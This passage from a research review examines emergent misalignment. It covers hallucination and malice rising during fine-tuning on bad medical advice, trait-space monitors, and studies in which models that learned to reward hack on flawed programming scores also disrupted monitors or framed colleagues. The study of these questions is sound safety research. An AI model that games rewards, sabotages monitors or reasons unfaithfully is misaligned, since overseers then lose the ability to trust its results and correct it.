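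In the medical runs with bad answers, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. The model trained on strongly bad answers reached a malice score of 47 by step 20. In the mathematical runs, hallucination rose above 60, but malice stayed below 0.75. Malice also stayed near zero in the runs with normal answers.

The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives the medical lag as 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets are only six or seven checkpoints apart. The figure may refer to the peaks, since hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between 15 and 40. However, the slides give a peak malice score of about 40, which is lower than their score for step 20. The order of the two failures is therefore more reliable than the length of the lag.

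Even the order in which the failures appear depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also used bad medical advice, and in most of their models that showed both failures, broad misalignment came before untruthfulness. Inventing facts and repeating popular myths are different failures. Training on false medical answers may almost directly teach a model to state falsehoods, which would explain why hallucination rose by the first checkpoint. Hallucination in this study could then be closer to the narrow task itself than to a side effect of it.

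#### Whether the lag fits a common origin

The simplest common origin would be a single change that is enough to produce both failures. The mathematical runs are evidence against this, because whatever raised hallucination in them was not enough to produce malice.

Under the threshold argument described earlier, hallucination and malice could still have a common origin if both depend on a shared tendency to give harmful or careless replies, and malice requires more of it. Hallucination peaked at about 95 in medicine, so the tendency may have grown strong enough there to cross the threshold for malice, but not in mathematics. The existing checkpoints can partly test this. If malice had already begun in the medical runs when hallucination passed 60, a shared threshold would not explain its absence from mathematics.

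The researchers favour the explanation that hallucination and malice come from separate changes in the model. They suggest that the model already had a capacity for hallucination from pretraining, which safety training only suppressed, so a little bad data was enough to release it. Malice would require reversing more of the safety training, which takes longer. This explanation fits the order in which the failures appeared. It also fits the mathematical runs if training on wrong sums doesn't reverse any safety training. But it remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't intervene on either failure.

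A causal chain from hallucination to malice is harder to reconcile with the results. If hallucination led to malice on its own, malice should eventually have appeared in mathematics too. Hallucination could still contribute to malice in medicine, where a false statement can hurt someone.

The evidence for the lag comes from only two medical runs on one small model, so it's too early to call the lag constant. The malicious medical answers also became about 25% less coherent, and some of the judge's scores may reflect that incoherence. Answer length is another possible cause, since Rao and colleagues found that matching it changed how quickly misalignment seemed to appear and disappear.

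### Traits that move together inside the model

Internal measurements might show a connection that behavioural tests miss. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their method resembles the persona vector extraction described earlier. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful and harmless data and measured how far each model had moved along each direction every 10 steps.

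Across 48 runs, a single combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Models moved mainly towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Overlap among the seven trait directions could have produced this pattern by itself, but one combination still dominated after Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. Movement in that direction is therefore partly an effect of fine-tuning these models on any data, so it doesn't by itself show that the failures have a common origin. The distance moved didn't determine how often a model gave misaligned answers either. Two Llama runs had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

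The differences between the traits were more informative than how they moved together. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor on all seven measurements and tested it on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised false alarms at 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it warned at or before the checkpoint where the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. A developer could use such a monitor to decide when to run slower behavioural tests, but it doesn't identify which change produced which failure.

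### Reward hacking and broader misalignment

Reinforcement learning is a more natural setting than SFT for testing whether one failure leads to another, because the model can discover the first failure through its own attempts. However, it is still hard to tell when reward hacking starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking seeded during SFT grows under reinforcement learning and spreads to new kinds of task, so testing only the reinforcement-learning checkpoints could date the onset too late.

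According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in its own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Anthropic had not published the weights or training details. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS.

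Golechha and colleagues trained the models on hard programming problems in environments with known flaws in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and included an instruction not to exploit them. In the other, the models learned about the flaws beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The researchers ran each model in the document version twice, with different seeds. For comparison, they also ran the same training with the flaws removed.

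In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the four document runs in which the model learned to hack.

| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
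| Olmo 3 7B, seed 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, seed 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B, seed 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B, seed 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The same run can look badly misaligned or nearly normal, depending on the test. In the first row, framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the total. The published average for that run is 12.8%, which is the sum of the four figures divided by six, so two tests that Golechha and colleagues say they dropped seem to be counted as zeros. A single test could make an average like this rise at the same checkpoint as reward hacking, and a graph of the average would look like a general change in behaviour.

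Different models also failed different tests. In the prompted version, GPT-OSS 20B disrupted a monitor 18% of the time and framed a colleague 4% of the time, while one Olmo 3 7B run had rates of 1% and 18%. Some tests may not detect misalignment well in these models. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, which is known to cause broad misalignment in other models, its scores on the general and alignment questions hardly rose either.

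#### What the replication says about timing

The replication gives little information about when misalignment began. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one run, an Olmo 3 7B run from the document version. In each of the others, they tested one hand-picked checkpoint from just after hacking had peaked. A single checkpoint can show that hacking and misalignment are both present, but not which began first or whether misalignment was still growing.

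In Olmo 32B, misalignment was significantly higher than in the comparison run without exploitable flaws. In Olmo 7B the difference was less clear, because the comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment without learning to hack.

Some misalignment also appeared too early for reward hacking to have caused it. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, training on the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic found no such rise. Training on text about reward hacking may have been enough to change these models, or the documents may have damaged their earlier training more generally. A comparison with models trained on documents about a neutral subject would help separate these explanations.

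Two of the side experiments could have provided a much better test of a causal link. In one, Golechha and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, which changed how soon the model learned to hack. It learned earliest when the prompt asked it to hack. If they had also tested misalignment at each checkpoint, they could have seen whether its onset moved too. In the other, the model in some long runs learned to hack, lost nearly all its reward, and then learned to hack again. The researchers don't report whether misalignment fell and rose along with hacking, which would have been better evidence than a single joint rise.

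A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. With a higher penalty, the models still hacked, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, and they seemed less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues suspect that models that hack without reasoning about it have memorized the trick, and memorized hacking might spread less to other behaviour. But misalignment could also be harder to detect when the reasoning is unfaithful. The comparison lacked repeat runs.

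### Hacking without broader misalignment

A later experiment produced reward hacking with almost no sign of broader misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on varied programming environments with exploitable scoring. They didn't tell the models about the flaws, either in prompts or in documents.

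Both models learned to hack, and this partly carried over to tasks unlike those in training, where they tried to cheat much more often than the original models did and succeeded more often. On one new task, hacking rose steadily during training. But the models often gave up after trying one trick, and they hacked much less outside programming.

Scores stayed close to zero on tests of broader misalignment, including the six from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that hacking was evil and that it must never do it. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and misalignment didn't change.

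These two models learned to reward hack without becoming broadly misaligned, which rules out the strongest form of the claim, that learning to reward hack always makes a model broadly misaligned. A link could still exist in models with different earlier training, and Yudelson and Ivanov consider several reasons why their models showed none.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the choice of models probably doesn't explain the lack of broader misalignment under reinforcement learning, because both models became misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour. They also cite Golechha and colleagues, who found some misalignment in GPT-OSS. That finding gives their argument less support than it seems to, because the clearer cases were in the 20-billion-parameter model. The 120-billion-parameter model, which Yudelson and Ivanov used, showed only a minimal increase in the prompted version, and its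 misalignment score fell when Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the prompt with the documents. The same model has therefore shown little broader misalignment under reinforcement learning in two separate projects, so the choice of model is a better explanation than Yudelson and Ivanov suggest. Fine-tuning the model on someone else's bad answers may affect it differently from rewarding its own bad answers.

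Another possibility is that a model with many different flaws to exploit might learn a set of tricks instead of coming to treat cheating as part of its character. Golechha and colleagues had guessed that variety would instead force the model to learn a more general tendency and so increase misalignment. The results for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS count against that guess, but they don't establish the first explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

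The missing documents could also matter, because reading about reward hacking might teach a model to treat it as a single trait and associate that trait with bad character. Learning to hack would then bring other bad behaviour with it. The Olmo results on this are mixed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average misalignment score was about 4% in the prompted runs singled out as most misaligned and 10 to 13% in the document runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was about 6% in both. Some prompted runs did become misaligned, so documents aren't strictly necessary, though a prompt that describes the flaws and forbids using them might have a similar effect.

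Finally, the training may have been too weak. Kimi K2.5 was hard to train and never learned to hack in one of the environments, and GPT-OSS began to produce random text near the end of its run. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run but accept that the settings may have been poor. However, GPT-OSS hacked often and openly, so too little hacking can't explain why it didn't become misaligned.

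The published record may also make the link between reward hacking and broad misalignment look stronger than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking had failed and were never published. This is hearsay, but failed attempts are easy to leave unpublished.

The most useful next experiment would train one model in the same environments with and without documents about hacking, use several seeds, and run every misalignment test at every checkpoint. Neutral documents and flawless scoring would serve as controls. If misalignment followed hacking only in the runs with the hacking documents, the connection would come from what the model had learned to associate with hacking, not from hacking itself.

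Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. If the framework works for pairs of failures, researchers could use it to tell whether training reinforces reward hacking and misalignment separately, or reinforces only reward hacking while misalignment rises alongside it.
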